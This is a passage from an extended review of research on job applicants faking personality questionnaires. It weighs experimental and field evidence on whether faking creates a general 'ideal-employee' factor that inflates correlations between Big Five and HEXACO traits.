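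Some studies of applicants found no change in the correlations between traits, which Ziegler and Buehner attribute to combining applicants for different jobs. Suppose that half of a sample want jobs that require extraversion and half want jobs where it is irrelevant, while all the jobs require conscientiousness. In each group, half the applicants fake by adding one standard deviation to their scores on the traits their job requires. Conscientiousness and extraversion then correlate at 0.36 in the first group, 0.18 in the second, and 0.27 in the whole sample. With many jobs and traits, strong but different patterns of correlation could combine into a weak one.

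However, a trait that nearly every employer wants has a positive weight for nearly every job. If conscientiousness and emotional stability are such traits, as the average rises in Birkeland and colleagues' review suggest, faking should still make them rise and fall together in a sample that pools applicants for different jobs.

A single weight may not suit even one item. Seitz describes a study in which 63 people rated how good each possible answer would look from someone applying for a bank apprenticeship. For a statement about being known as a perfectionist, stronger agreement looked better up to a point, but full agreement looked slightly worse. For a statement about preferring new ideas to tried and tested methods, the middle of the scale looked best. To give that answer, an applicant who loves new ideas would have to lower their score on the item, while one who dislikes them would have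 to raise it. Faking would then move both applicants towards the middle, which no fixed value of b can represent.

### Looking for the factor with a bifactor model

If faking is a common source of variation in answers about different traits, researchers can try to estimate it from those answers. They usually use a bifactor model, in which each item loads on its own trait and on a general factor shared by all the items. The standard version keeps all the factors uncorrelated, but some researchers, including Anglim and colleagues, let the traits correlate.

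To test whether the general factor is needed, researchers fit two models to the same answers. In the first, each item loads only on its trait, and the traits may correlate. The second adds the general factor. Researchers then compare how well each model fits, often using chi-square, a statistic that is larger when the fit is worse.

The comparison favours the second model because it is more flexible. For a 60-item questionnaire, it has 60 extra loadings to adjust, so it will nearly always fit at least a little better. Researchers therefore test whether chi-square falls by more than the extra loadings would achieve by chance. In a large sample, even a trivial improvement can pass this test, so they also use measures of fit that penalise complexity.

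These measures don't fully solve the problem. *Investigating the genetic architecture of general and specific psychopathology in adolescence* compared a bifactor model of psychiatric symptoms in 3,650 people with a model that had only correlated factors. The bifactor model fit better even on measures with a penalty, but on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, it scored 0.965 and the other model scored 0.961. The researchers reported results from both models because of concerns that bifactor models fit noise as well as real patterns.

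Bifactor models also tend to fit better even when people have no reason to fake. Biderman and colleagues cite a range of evidence of this in multi-trait questionnaires, including Big Five and HEXACO questionnaires. A better fit among applicants is therefore weak evidence of an ideal-employee factor unless the factor is stronger than, or different from, the one in a comparison group.

### What the general factor absorbs

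The more serious difficulty is that a general factor captures whatever the traits have in common, whatever the source. In the first row of the worked example's table, nobody fakes, but the traits still correlate at 0.20. A general factor on which every trait loads 0.45 reproduces these correlations perfectly, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. When half the people add one standard deviation, the loadings rise to 0.60. The covariance between any two traits is now 0.45, but 0.20 of that was there before anyone faked, so more than two-fifths of what this stronger factor captures is real overlap between the traits, not faking.

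Correcting for the factor then also removes real correlation between traits. Traits that truly correlate at 0.20 appear unrelated, and a person's conscientiousness score in the model reflects only the part of conscientiousness that is unrelated to their other traits. Seitz notes that one can no longer interpret what remains as the personality traits themselves.

Separate traits may also rise and fall together for reasons other than faking and real overlap. Ziegler and Buehner mention item wording and the effects of having one person rate everything. Biderman and colleagues add the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Researchers can partly separate this habit from the other causes by including negatively worded items. Someone who agrees both that they are tidy and that they leave a mess is showing the habit, whereas someone who wants to look good will agree with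 the first statement and reject the second.

Faking is hard to tell apart from a genuinely good character because both lead to the same answers. Items that measure a trait without making the person look better or worse would help, but there are few of them. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues report that for 87.5 and 94.5 percent of personality items in two studies, answers generally looked better the more of the trait they expressed. They note that in the extreme case, where a test measures one trait and the answers to every item become steadily more desirable, a model cannot estimate the trait and faking separately.

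Another approach is to check whether the general factor correlates with a scale designed to measure socially desirable responding. Ziegler and Buehner reject this because such scales partly measure real personality, so a correlation could equally mean that the factor is a real trait. They propose instead to test everyone twice and randomly choose who is told to fake the second time. If the general factor then changes only in the group told to fake, faking is the only plausible reason.

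## What happens to the traits when people are told to fake?

An experiment can separate the effect of the situation from differences between applicants and other people. The researcher either asks the same people to answer twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying for something, or randomly assigns each person one of the two instructions.

### Looking good in general and looking good for a job

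Pauls and Crost (2005), in *Effects of different instructional sets on the construct validity of the NEO-PI-R*, compared two kinds of faking instruction on the 240-item version of Costa and McCrae's inventory. One was to fake good. The other, which had two versions, was to answer as an applicant for a particular job. Under the general instruction, people strongly changed their scores on every trait, and nearly all the correlations between traits rose. Under the job instructions, people changed their scores on some traits more than others, and correlations rose only for traits that people had rated as important or unimportant for the job.

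The word "unimportant" is puzzling. Ziegler and Buehner's summary of the study mentions only the traits that people considered relevant. Perhaps people play down a trait they think is useless for the job, which could make it correlate strongly but negatively with the traits they exaggerate.

The difference between the instructions matters because people can fake either by picking whichever answer sounds better or by imagining someone who is right for the job and answering as that person would. The first method should improve scores on every trait whatever the job, as happened when Pauls and Crost told people to fake good. The results for specific jobs suggest that people were picturing the role. If so, the ideal-employee factor may contain different traits for applicants to different jobs.

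Dodaj (2012), in *Social Desirability and Self-Reports*, asked 200 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina to complete a Big Five questionnaire both honestly and as the ideal candidate for each of two jobs, manager of a large enterprise and classroom teacher. The table gives the rise over the honest scores in standard deviations. "Intellect" is this test's version of openness.

| Trait | As a manager | As a teacher |
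|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Emotional stability | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Intellect | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The would-be managers left their agreeableness almost unchanged. They had room to raise it, since the same students did so as would-be teachers. *How Emotional Intelligence Might Get You the Job* reports a similar experiment, in which 129 students changed their scores to suit the different profiles of a lawyer and a file clerk.

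People also seem to choose which items to fake. In interviews for Ziegler's (2006) *Situational Demand and Its Impact on Construct and Criterion Validity*, 50 people explained how they had faked a questionnaire. They faked only the items they thought were important and answered the rest honestly or neutrally. They judged importance by what they knew about the requirements and by their own theories about what the items measured.

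There is some evidence of this among real applicants. In *Applicant faking of personality inventories in college admission*, 840 people took a personality test when they applied and again ten months later under standard instructions. Their answers shifted more on items they considered relevant to the profession. Weissenbacher and colleagues may have found no such link only because their applicants largely agreed about what matters.

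People do not always fake selectively. When Krahe and Herrmann (2003) told participants to distort their answers on certain scales, the participants also shifted their answers on the other scales in the same direction. With no job to imagine, they may have relied on a general idea of a good or bad person.

Dodaj's data also suggest a general tendency to exaggerate. The students answered two scales of exaggerated claims, one about power and competence and the other about virtue. Scores on the two scales were almost uncorrelated when the students answered honestly (0.04), but correlated at 0.55 when they posed as managers and at 0.59 when they posed as teachers. The role affected which kind of claim students exaggerated most, but in both roles, students who exaggerated one kind more than their peers tended to exaggerate the other more too.

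### Two traits become hard to tell apart

Ziegler and Buehner examined the correlations in more detail by giving 341 psychology students the 240-item inventory twice, with about two hours of other tests in between. They told 167 randomly chosen students to answer honestly both times. The other 174 answered honestly the first time, then imagined the second time that the test would decide whether they could study psychology. They were also told that an expert would check for obvious faking.

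The honest group's averages hardly changed. In the faking group, emotional stability and conscientiousness each rose by about 1.7 standard deviations of the honest scores, agreeableness by about 0.7 and extraversion by about 0.5. Average openness stayed the same. Ziegler and Buehner attribute this to students thinking that openness would not help them succeed in psychology. But openness scores became about a quarter less spread out, so some students may have lowered theirs while others raised them.

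The next table shows how the other four traits correlated in the faking group. The last column gives the correlations after Ziegler and Buehner used a statistical model to remove the effect of faking.

| Pair of traits | Honest | Faking | Faking removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability and conscientiousness | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
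| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Emotional stability and extraversion | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.16 | about 0 |

The largest increase by far was in the correlation between the two traits that the students faked most. It reached 0.72, which means that either score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. In the group that answered honestly twice, the same correlation only rose from 0.33 to 0.36.

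Faking left three of the six correlations almost unchanged. In the simple equation for faking, people who fake more do so on every trait, so emotional stability and agreeableness should also have become more closely related. Students raised their scores on both, but the two did not become more closely related. Perhaps the students who exaggerated their calmness most were not those who exaggerated their kindness most. The experiment supports the idea that faking can merge separate traits, although not all of them merged.

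### Separating faking from the traits

Ziegler and Buehner's model has a factor for each of the four traits, based on the answers from both tests. It also has two general factors, one for all the answers on the first test and one for all the answers on the second. A trait should affect a person's answers on both tests, while an instruction to fake should affect only those on the second.

In the group that answered honestly twice, the two general factors correlated at 0.78, so people who scored high on the first usually scored high on the second. In the faking group, the correlation was only 0.23. Ziegler and Buehner therefore interpreted the second general factor in the faking group as faking.

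When the model included the ideal-employee factor, the groups' averages differed significantly only on conscientiousness, and only slightly (0.13). The inflated correlations also disappeared. But the model did not simply restore the honest answers, because it also removed the 0.39 correlation between emotional stability and extraversion that existed before anyone was told to fake. The correlation between extraversion and agreeableness, which had been weak and positive, became negative.

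Ziegler and Buehner take the small remaining correlations as support for the view that the overlap among the Big Five is bias. This conclusion is too strong for their experiment, because a general factor can capture real overlap between traits as well as faking. They call for more research because they used only one questionnaire.

An employer could not easily use this model either, because it relies on the honest first test. In the faking group's second test, the conscientiousness subscales no longer loaded significantly on conscientiousness and instead loaded strongly on the faking factor. Most of the model's information about how conscientious these students were must therefore have come from the first test.

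Ziegler's earlier work shows how hard it is to study faking without an honest test for comparison. He reanalysed the answers of 912 men in the Estonian military, who had taken the inventory once without being told to fake. He added a general factor to explain a strong correlation between neuroticism and conscientiousness. Officers scored highest on this factor, which he interpreted as a sign that they felt the most pressure to look good. But officers may also be calmer and better organised than recruits. Ziegler acknowledged that a single test cannot cleanly separate personality from the situation.

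### The general factor under different instructions

In *The General Factor of Personality and faking*, Schermer, Goffin and Krammer (2019) studied two groups of students who had taken a personality test when they successfully applied to train as teachers. Each group had taken a different test. After admission, the students retook their test with instructions to answer honestly, to fake good or to reproduce the answers they had given as applicants.

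In both groups, the general factor was strongest among students who were faking good, where it accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance. It was also strong in the original applications, but less so. On a test with five equally correlated traits, the first principal component accounts for 50 percent of the variance when each pair of traits correlates at about 0.38.

Schermer and colleagues conclude that psychologists should interpret the general factor cautiously in applied settings. Ziegler and Buehner's correlation of 0.23 is another reason for caution. Honest and faked answers can both produce a general factor, but a person who scores high on one factor need not score high on the other.

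### One ideal or two?

Tonković Grabovac, Jerneić and Galić (2012), in *The Effects of Faking on the Construct Validity of Personality Questionnaires*, looked at how the structure changes as people fake more. In Zagreb, 412 students and recent graduates completed a 300-item questionnaire honestly and then as if competing for a scholarship. The researchers added up how far each person's five trait scores had moved and divided the sample by that total into lighter and heavier fakers.

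The questionnaire has 30 subscales, six for each trait. In the honest answers, the subscales formed the expected five factors. The researchers measured how closely the factors in the faked answers matched these, using a coefficient that equals 1 when two patterns of loadings have the same shape. A value of at least 0.85 indicates fair similarity. The coefficient was 0.89 for lighter fakers and 0.75 for heavier ones. Among the heavier fakers, neuroticism and openness no longer appeared as separate factors.

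Two large factors appeared in both groups. The first described someone competent, dominant, calm and intellectual, and the second someone agreeable, warm and reliable. Tonković Grabovac and colleagues compare the first to the ideal-employee factor. But Schmit and Ryan's ideal employee was also courteous and considerate, so the resemblance is only partial.

The method partly explains why this result seems to conflict with the idea of a single general factor. The researchers extracted five factors and rotated them, redistributing the loadings to make each factor easier to interpret. The rotation they used keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to spread a general factor's influence over several of them. A bifactor model of the same answers might have found a general factor as well as the two kinds of flattery.

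### Do such experiments exaggerate?

In *Substance versus style*, Smith and Ellingson (2002) object that most evidence of faking damaging the structure of personality tests comes from studies that told people to fake good. They argue that such instructions make people distort their answers more than real applicants would. Volunteers have permission to lie and risk nothing, whereas an applicant may worry about being caught. Smith and Ellingson's own study of real settings found little damage.

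People told to fake tend to change their scores more than real applicants do. Ziegler and Buehner's students raised their conscientiousness by 1.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for Weissenbacher and colleagues' real applicants. Tonković Grabovac and colleagues' lighter fakers also raised theirs by 1.7, although the researchers suggest that this group may resemble real applicants. The heavier fakers raised theirs by 4.25. Martínez and Salgado found that faking on forced-choice tests was also generally greater in experiments than among applicants.

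But the correlations between traits depend on how much people differ in their faking, not on how much scores rise on average, and people differ even when given the same instruction. Guenole, Brown and Lim gave 516 people a test of socially desirable responding under honest and faking instructions, and estimated that about a third did not follow the instruction to fake. Ziegler likewise found extreme fakers, slight fakers and people who answered normally.

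Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that two-thirds of people fake and that all the traits truly correlate at 0.20. If faking raises each faker's score on every trait by 1.7 standard deviations, the correlations rise to 0.51. If it raises each score by only half a standard deviation, they rise to 0.24. An effect that is obvious in an experiment could therefore be barely visible among applicants, which makes Smith and Ellingson's objection a strong one.

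Pauls and Crost conclude more narrowly from their results that researchers should replace the general instruction to fake good with instructions to answer as an applicant. These instructions could have a different flaw, since they may make people think about how they behave at work rather than in general.

Röhner, Degro and colleagues (2025), in *A Registered Report to Disentangle the Effects of Frame of Reference*, had 309 people complete three HEXACO scales four times, combining either ordinary or job-application instructions with either general items or items about work. The job-application instructions made people think more about work, but less than the work items did. The instructions also changed the scores, by similar amounts whether or not the items mentioned work. An exploratory analysis suggested that thinking about work did not explain the effect of the instructions. Röhner and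 colleagues conclude that prompting people to think about work does not threaten faking experiments, although they examined average scores, not the correlations between traits.

Even an exaggerated experiment can show that an instruction changes the correlations when the same people answer the same questions. Anglim and colleagues note that the difference between an item's average under honest and faking instructions measures how desirable it is to agree with the item, so researchers can use it to check whether the items that load most strongly on a general factor among real applicants are also the most desirable.

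## Does the factor appear among real job applicants?

When volunteers are told to fake, their scores on separate traits can merge, but job applicants aren't told to fake and change their answers less. Field studies since Schmit and Ryan's 1993 report have reached opposite conclusions about the ideal-employee factor, partly because they tested different things. Some tested whether applicants' desirable answers share a common factor at all, while others tested whether that factor is stronger when a job is at stake, which requires a comparison group.

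### Early follow-ups

Cellar and colleagues came closest to replicating the 1993 finding. They found that a six-factor model fit flight attendant trainees' answers better than a five-factor model. But this does not show that hiring produced the sixth factor, because adding a general factor usually improves the fit in anonymous research too.

Collins and Gleaves (1998), in *Race, job applicants, and the five-factor model of personality*, used a checklist of paired opposite adjectives to test whether the five-factor model held equally well for 184 African American and 168 Caucasian job applicants. They found moderate support for the model. A moderate fit leaves room for another factor, but the result is better evidence for the Big Five among applicants than for a sixth factor.

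### Separating faking from habits of answering

The most detailed recent evidence for the factor comes from 3,046 people who applied for apprenticeships at a German financial organisation. They answered 48 Big Five items on a seven-point scale. In 2025, Seitz and colleagues fitted a series of models to these answers, each including one more reason than the last why a person might choose a particular answer.

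The models treat each answer option separately. Number the options from 0 to 6 and call an option k. In a simple version with one trait T and faking F, option k has an attractiveness of

Vₖ = a·k·T + b·sₖ·F + cₖ

The first term makes higher options more attractive to people with more of the trait. In the second, sₖ is how desirable option k looks to an employer, so people who fake more are drawn to the options that look best. The slope a measures how strongly the item reflects the trait, b measures how strongly it reflects faking, and cₖ allows some options to be more popular regardless of either. The probability of choosing option k is exp(Vₖ) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all seven options.

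The values of sₖ came from the 63 people mentioned earlier, who rated how good each answer would look from someone applying for a bank apprenticeship. Seitz and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, fixed them in the model, and estimated only how strongly each item reflected faking. These slopes averaged 1.69. If two applicants were otherwise alike but one faked one standard deviation more, that applicant had about 5.4 times the odds (exp 1.69) of choosing an answer rated 1 over an answer rated 0 on a typical item.

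Unlike the usual bifactor model, this one can therefore handle items on which moderate agreement looks best.

The full model also includes two response habits unrelated to an item's content. One dimension represents a preference for the ends of the scale (options 0 and 6), and another represents a preference for the midpoint. The table shows how the estimated correlations between the Big Five changed as Seitz and colleagues added each dimension.

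| What the model includes | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five only | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Plus preference for the ends of the scale | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Plus preference for the midpoint | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Plus faking | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

About two-fifths of the fall between the first and last rows happened before faking was added to the model. Almost all of that part came when the preference for the ends of the scale was added. Applicants mostly answer on the favourable side of the scale, so those who prefer the ends get very high scores on every trait, and those who avoid them get more moderate scores across them all. Hired applicants and current employees did not differ significantly in this preference, which suggests that it was mostly a habit rather than a way of faking.

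Adding faking to the model then cut the average correlation between traits from 0.46 to 0.19. It also improved the model's fit, lowering chi-square by 1,553, compared with about 55 expected if the 55 additional parameters had captured nothing. The correlation between extraversion and agreeableness fell from 0.37 to zero, and the one between emotional stability and openness fell from 0.33 to −0.02, but emotional stability and agreeableness still correlated at 0.48.

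To check whether the new dimension measured faking, Seitz and colleagues compared 546 applicants who were later hired with 365 apprentices who were already employed and took the test to help evaluate it. The hired applicants scored one standard deviation higher on faking. The groups were not perfectly matched, since the hired applicants were about three years younger. But the hired applicants' average faking score was only slightly above that of all applicants, so the employer's choice of whom to hire can't explain most of the difference. The groups' differences on the Big Five shrank once the model included faking, though all except the difference in openness remained significant.

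### What the falling correlations show

These results are good evidence that applicants' answers to items about different traits share something related to desirability. Outside raters decided in advance which answers looked good, so the dimension could not just be whatever the answers had in common.

These correlations are much weaker evidence that applying for a job caused the overlap. Seitz and colleagues estimated them only among applicants, then used the same model to score the employees. Without separate estimates for employees, we can't tell whether the first figure in the table would have been 0.65 or 0.35 in a group with nothing at stake.

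In a meta-analysis whose estimates Seitz and colleagues used in their 2024 simulation, the Big Five correlate at an average of 0.31 after allowing for measurement error. The applicants' 0.46 is above this rough benchmark, and the corrected 0.19 is below it. The corrected figure may be low because the traits in this test overlap less than in most. Otherwise, the model removed some overlap that exists even when no job is at stake, along with the overlap that faking added.

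Some of the overlap may also have moved into the correlations between faking and the traits, which the standard bifactor model doesn't allow. Faking correlated with all five traits, at around 0.3 for four of them and 0.58 for agreeableness. Either agreeable applicants faked more, or the faking dimension includes part of agreeableness.

The simulation does counter one objection, that a model with a faking dimension will always find lower correlations between traits. Seitz and colleagues generated artificial answers with known trait correlations and known amounts of faking. When there was no faking, the model with a faking dimension estimated the correlations without bias. When there was faking, a model without that dimension overestimated them, especially if faking had a strong effect and stronger agreement looked better on nearly all the items. Adding the dimension reduced the error, but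 removed it completely only when the items varied more in which answer looked best.

However, the simulated test-takers had only traits, habits of answering and faking. They had no sincere but flattering self-image, which could produce the same pattern of answers. The simulation therefore shows that the model can recover faking when faking is the only source of desirable answers besides the traits, but it does not show that the bank applicants' extra dimension came from deliberate faking.

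### Sorting individual answers

An applicant may answer honestly about how sociable they are but exaggerate how hard-working they are. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, therefore classified individual answers rather than applicants. In their data, 1,824 applicants for police traineeships in Germany answered 31 items on emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness. Each item had its own page, so the computer could record how long each answer took.

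The model uses the same three ways of answering that Seitz used to sort whole people: honest, edited (a mixture of the trait and what looks desirable) and purely faked. As in the bank study, outside raters had judged how desirable each answer would look. Seitz and Ulitzsch assumed that edited answers take longest on average, because the applicant first works out the honest answer and then improves it. They made no assumption about whether honest or purely faked answers are faster.

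According to the model, 49 percent of answers were honest, 26 percent edited and 25 percent purely faked. Purely faked answers were fastest, with a median of 4.7 seconds, compared with 5.9 for honest answers and 6.5 for edited ones. The share of honest answers ranged from 29 to 66 percent across items.

How much the applicants differed from one another matters most for the factor. The model classified every answer as honest for 614 of them, about a third, and every answer as purely faked for only 17. Most of the rest switched between ways of answering. The applicants therefore included a large honest group as well as people who faked many of their answers.

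With traits alone, the model's predicted correlations among items typically differed from those in the data by 0.10. Adding a faking dimension shared by everyone reduced this gap to 0.064, and sorting the answers to let people switch strategies reduced it further to 0.054. Most of the improvement came from the faking dimension. In the final model, correlations among the three traits ranged from 0.20 to 0.36, which is ordinary for the Big Five.

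The exact shares are uncertain. When Seitz and Ulitzsch tested the model on artificial data, it classified only 63 percent of answers correctly, while calling every answer honest would have been right about half the time. In the real data, a simpler model that assumed each person used one strategy throughout estimated that 4 percent of answers were purely faked, compared with 25 percent in the first model.

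The two German studies also found different results about who fakes. Faking went with higher conscientiousness among the bank applicants (0.31) but lower conscientiousness among the police applicants (−0.24). The jobs and tests differed, but so did the models. The police model has no dimension for the tendency to choose the ends of the scale, so a conscientious applicant who chooses "applies fully" could get a high faking score from one model and a low one from the other. It is risky to treat the two faking dimensions as the same until researchers apply both models to the same answers.

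The police study also had no low-stakes group. Both studies make a strong case that desirability partly explains why applicants' answers correlate, but they don't show how much this also happens outside hiring.

### Studies that find the same structure

Ellingson, Smith and Sackett (2001), in *Investigating the Influence of Social Desirability on Personality Factor Structure*, analysed four large datasets from organisations, each with a different personality test. In each dataset, they used a social desirability scale to form one group of people who seemed honest and another who seemed to be giving highly desirable answers, then compared how the test's scales related to each other in the two groups. In all four datasets, desirable responding had little influence on the test's factor structure.

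Ellingson and colleagues found the same result on four tests, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one questionnaire. But the way they formed their groups could have hidden the effect, because separating honest people from fakers removes much of the variation in faking that raises the correlations.

In the earlier worked example, traits with a true correlation of 0.20 appear to correlate at 0.36 when half the people add one standard deviation to every score. Suppose a researcher separates the honest half from the faking half perfectly. Everyone in the faking group raises their scores by the same amount, so the traits still correlate at 0.20 within each group. The researcher would find identical structures in the two groups even though faking had greatly raised the correlations in the full sample. Real desirability scales separate people less well, partly because they also measure real personality.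 Still, Ellingson and colleagues' result is weak evidence about what happens when honest and faking applicants are analysed together, as they are in hiring.

Smith and Ellingson's study of real selection settings belongs on the same side of the dispute.

Two studies of the general factor of personality are more directly relevant. *The General Factor of Personality in selection and assessment samples* (2011) used groups of 44,971 and 7,793 people. A general factor explained about half the variance in the Big Five. People who took the test for selection showed signs of socially desirable responding, but neither the structure of the test nor the general factor changed.

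Half the variance is a large share, since the first principal component would explain only 38 percent if all five traits correlated at 0.23, the average in the meta-analysis that Anglim and colleagues cite. The test itself may account for the difference. Everyone in an assessment may also present themselves well, whether or not a particular job depends on it. That would have strengthened the factor in the comparison group too, making the groups look alike.

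*The Motivation and Opportunity for Socially Desirable Responding* compared selection and development more carefully. It matched its 3,980 candidates on gender, age and education. For each purpose, some candidates used rating scales and others used a forced-choice version. Selection changed average scores less on the forced-choice version, but the structure of the test and the general factor were very similar in all four groups.

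Unlike other field studies, this one also compares test formats. If exaggeration created most of the general factor, a format that limits exaggeration should weaken it. Instead, the factor stayed much the same in the format where average scores were less inflated. However, people who take a test for development may still care what an employer or assessor thinks. Comparing them with applicants therefore shows that selection adds little to the factor beyond what development already involves, not that being judged has no effect.

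Yang (2006) compared applicants with people already in jobs, using another Big Five test, the Global Personality Inventory. Applicants scored higher on average on all five traits. A social desirability factor appeared in both groups, and it did not affect how strongly the test's scales loaded on the Big Five. This fits the other null results, but it also suggests how to reconcile them with the German studies. The factor may be real among applicants and already present among people who aren't applying.

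### Higher scores on the same factor

Anglim and colleagues tested this idea using answers to the 200-item HEXACO questionnaire from people who had applied for many different jobs over several years. An Australian human resources consultancy provided the data. The comparison group came from the consultancy's contacts, who took the same questionnaire for confidential research and had a chance to win travel vouchers. The applicants were younger and more often women than the comparison group, so the researchers matched the groups on age and gender, which left 1,613 people in each.

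The applicants scored much higher on agreeableness (d = 1.06), honesty-humility (0.86), conscientiousness (0.77) and extraversion (0.73). They scored about the same on openness (0.09) and slightly lower on emotionality (−0.14). Within emotionality, they reported much less anxiety (−0.51) but somewhat more sentimentality (0.24), which suggests that they judged narrow qualities rather than simply raising or lowering their scores on whole traits.

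The applicants might really have been more agreeable and honest than the consultancy's contacts. But an average of 1.6 years later, 260 of the applicants and 347 members of the comparison group took a similar questionnaire, all of them for research this time. The next table shows the differences between these smaller groups at both times.

| Trait | First test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.36 |
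| Honesty-humility | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Most of the difference disappeared once nobody was applying for a job. Anglim and colleagues could not easily explain why some of it remained for agreeableness. For the other three traits, the follow-up is strong evidence that applying for a job had raised the scores.

The correlations between traits were nearly the same in both groups. The average correlation among the six traits, ignoring sign, was 0.22 for applicants and 0.21 for the comparison group. When Anglim and colleagues used a model that allows for measurement error, the averages were 0.40 and 0.37.

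These averages hide changes in individual correlations. The correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness rose from 0.19 to 0.35, a change far too large to attribute to chance in groups of this size. The correlation between extraversion and conscientiousness rose from 0.31 to 0.41, but that between honesty-humility and conscientiousness fell from 0.28 to 0.21. Employers don't clearly prefer high or low emotionality, so it may make sense to leave it out. In the model that allows for measurement error, the average correlation among the other five traits was 0.39 in the comparison group and 0.46 among applicants. The prospect of a job may therefore have strengthened the overlap a little, though by much less than the large rise in scores might suggest.

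Anglim and colleagues also extracted the first principal component of all the items, separately for each group. The items' loadings on this component correlated at 0.98 between applicants and people with nothing at stake. The items that best separated favourable from unfavourable self-descriptions were almost exactly the same in both groups.

A correlation of 0.98 shows that the loadings had the same pattern in both groups, but they could still all have been larger among applicants. The square of an item's loading is the share of its variance that the component explains. On the 100 items for which Anglim and colleagues summarise the loadings, that share averaged about 11 percent in the comparison group and 10 percent among applicants, so the component was no stronger among applicants.

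The same calculation gives a different result for people told to fake. Anglim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by MacCann (2013), in which 185 students answered those 100 items both normally and as if trying to get a job they wanted. The first component explained about 11 percent of the variance under normal instructions and 18 percent when the students imagined applying. The loadings again stayed much the same, correlating at 0.94. The questionnaire can therefore detect a stronger factor, but real applicants' answers didn't show one.

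Anglim and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model with an evaluative factor for all 200 items. Its loadings correlated at 0.86 with how much the students had changed each answer when they faked, which supports reading it as a measure of desirability. The model fit only slightly better when each group had its own loadings than when the groups shared them (0.782 against 0.776 on an index where 1 is perfect). A model without the evaluative factor reached 0.728. All these values are low, so none of the models fully describes people's answers, but the evaluative factor clearly improved the fit in both groups.

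Applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on this factor than the comparison group. Including the factor in the model reduced their average lead on the four inflated traits from 0.88 to 0.30, so it accounts for about two-thirds of that lead. The rest may reflect real differences between the groups, or qualities that applicants emphasised more than general desirability would predict.

On this evidence, applying for a job mostly raises people's scores on a factor that is already present in the comparison group. In that group, the factor may reflect a flattering self-image or genuinely good qualities rather than faking, and Anglim and colleagues expect that a reasonable part of it reflects good qualities. But the follow-up shows that most of the applicants' elevation on the factor was temporary.

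### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of correlation. The bank applicants' 0.65 allows for measurement error, unlike Anglim and colleagues' 0.22. The comparable figure for the Australian applicants is 0.40, or 0.46 without emotionality. Differences between the questionnaires might explain the remaining gap, which is still substantial. The German test measures five traits with 48 items, whereas the Australian one measures six, including honesty-humility, with 200. Nobody knows how strongly the German test's traits correlate when nothing is at stake.

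Results also depend on whether researchers analyse items or whole scales. A scale adds together items that differ in how good they make a person look, so it can hide a factor that affects some items more than others. This could have contributed to the null result of Ellingson and colleagues, who compared relations among scales. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anglim and colleagues analysed items and found nearly the same factor in both groups.

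The choice of comparison group may matter more. Schmit and Ryan compared applicants with students. Later studies used employees, candidates for development or a consultancy's professional contacts, who may all think of themselves in terms of work even when nothing depends on the test. Anglim and colleagues note that their comparison group's average correlation of 0.21 was high for the questionnaire, since the average was 0.13 in a representative sample of the general population. The applicants' 0.22 looks like a clear rise from 0.13, but the two samples came from different countries or populations and answered in different circumstances, so the gap may have nothing to do with self-presentation.

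This question matters to employers because they commonly check whether a personality test predicts performance by giving it to current employees, then assume the results will hold for applicants, as *Personality Test Validation Research* (2003) points out. Similar correlations in the two groups make that assumption safer, but they don't show that either group answers without considering the impression it makes.

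Another possible explanation is the mix of jobs. The bank, police and flight attendant studies each looked at people in or entering one line of work, while the Australian applicants wanted many different jobs. Ziegler and Buehner suggest that pooling applicants for different jobs could weaken the factor, but Anglim and colleagues have evidence that this effect would be limited. They reanalysed ratings of how desirable each answer would look from a nurse, a used-car salesperson, a firefighter and someone applying for a job in general. How good an answer looked overall accounted for 45 percent of the variance in the ratings, and differences between jobs in how good particular answers looked accounted for only 6 percent, so most desirable answers seem to be desirable for almost any job. Applicants' actual answers could still differ more between jobs, since Dodaj's students raised their agreeableness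 for a teaching job but hardly at all for a managerial one.

The best explanation for the null results is probably that applicants often fake by similar amounts. In Anglim and colleagues' bifactor model, applicants scored higher on the evaluative factor than the comparison group, but their scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation 0.74 times as large. Anglim and colleagues caution that the narrowing may be partly an artefact, because on some items the answer that looks best is just below the top of the scale, and applicants would cluster at that answer.

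On a scale that ends at 5, the comparison group averaged 3.17 on agreeableness and the applicants averaged 3.60, about 23 percent of the way from the comparison group's average to the top. The figure is almost the same for conscientiousness (23 percent), extraversion (24 percent) and honesty-humility (26 percent). If every applicant had moved the same fraction of the way to the top, as in the earlier example of applicants moving towards an ideal answer, the standard deviations would have shrunk by that fraction and the correlations would not have changed. The standard deviations fell by between 16 and 27 percent, so this explanation roughly fits the data.

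This seems to conflict with another of their results, but that result can't be used to distinguish a few applicants faking a lot from a general, modest rise in scores. By comparing first and follow-up scores, they classified 30 percent of applicants as faking, against 3.5 percent of the comparison group. A distinct minority of fakers could produce this difference, but so could a similar rise for everyone, which would also push more people over a fixed threshold. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. With the strictest one they tried, it fell to 7 percent of applicants and none of the comparison group.

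The police data point to greater differences between applicants, with a third answering honestly throughout and many others faking some answers completely. The two groups may have behaved differently, since school leavers and young adults competing for a traineeship may vary more than experienced workers in how well they understand what an employer wants. But the difference may also come from the models. Seitz and Ulitzsch's model sorts answers into distinct kinds, whereas Anglim and colleagues' places people along a continuous factor, so the same behaviour could produce different patterns in the results.

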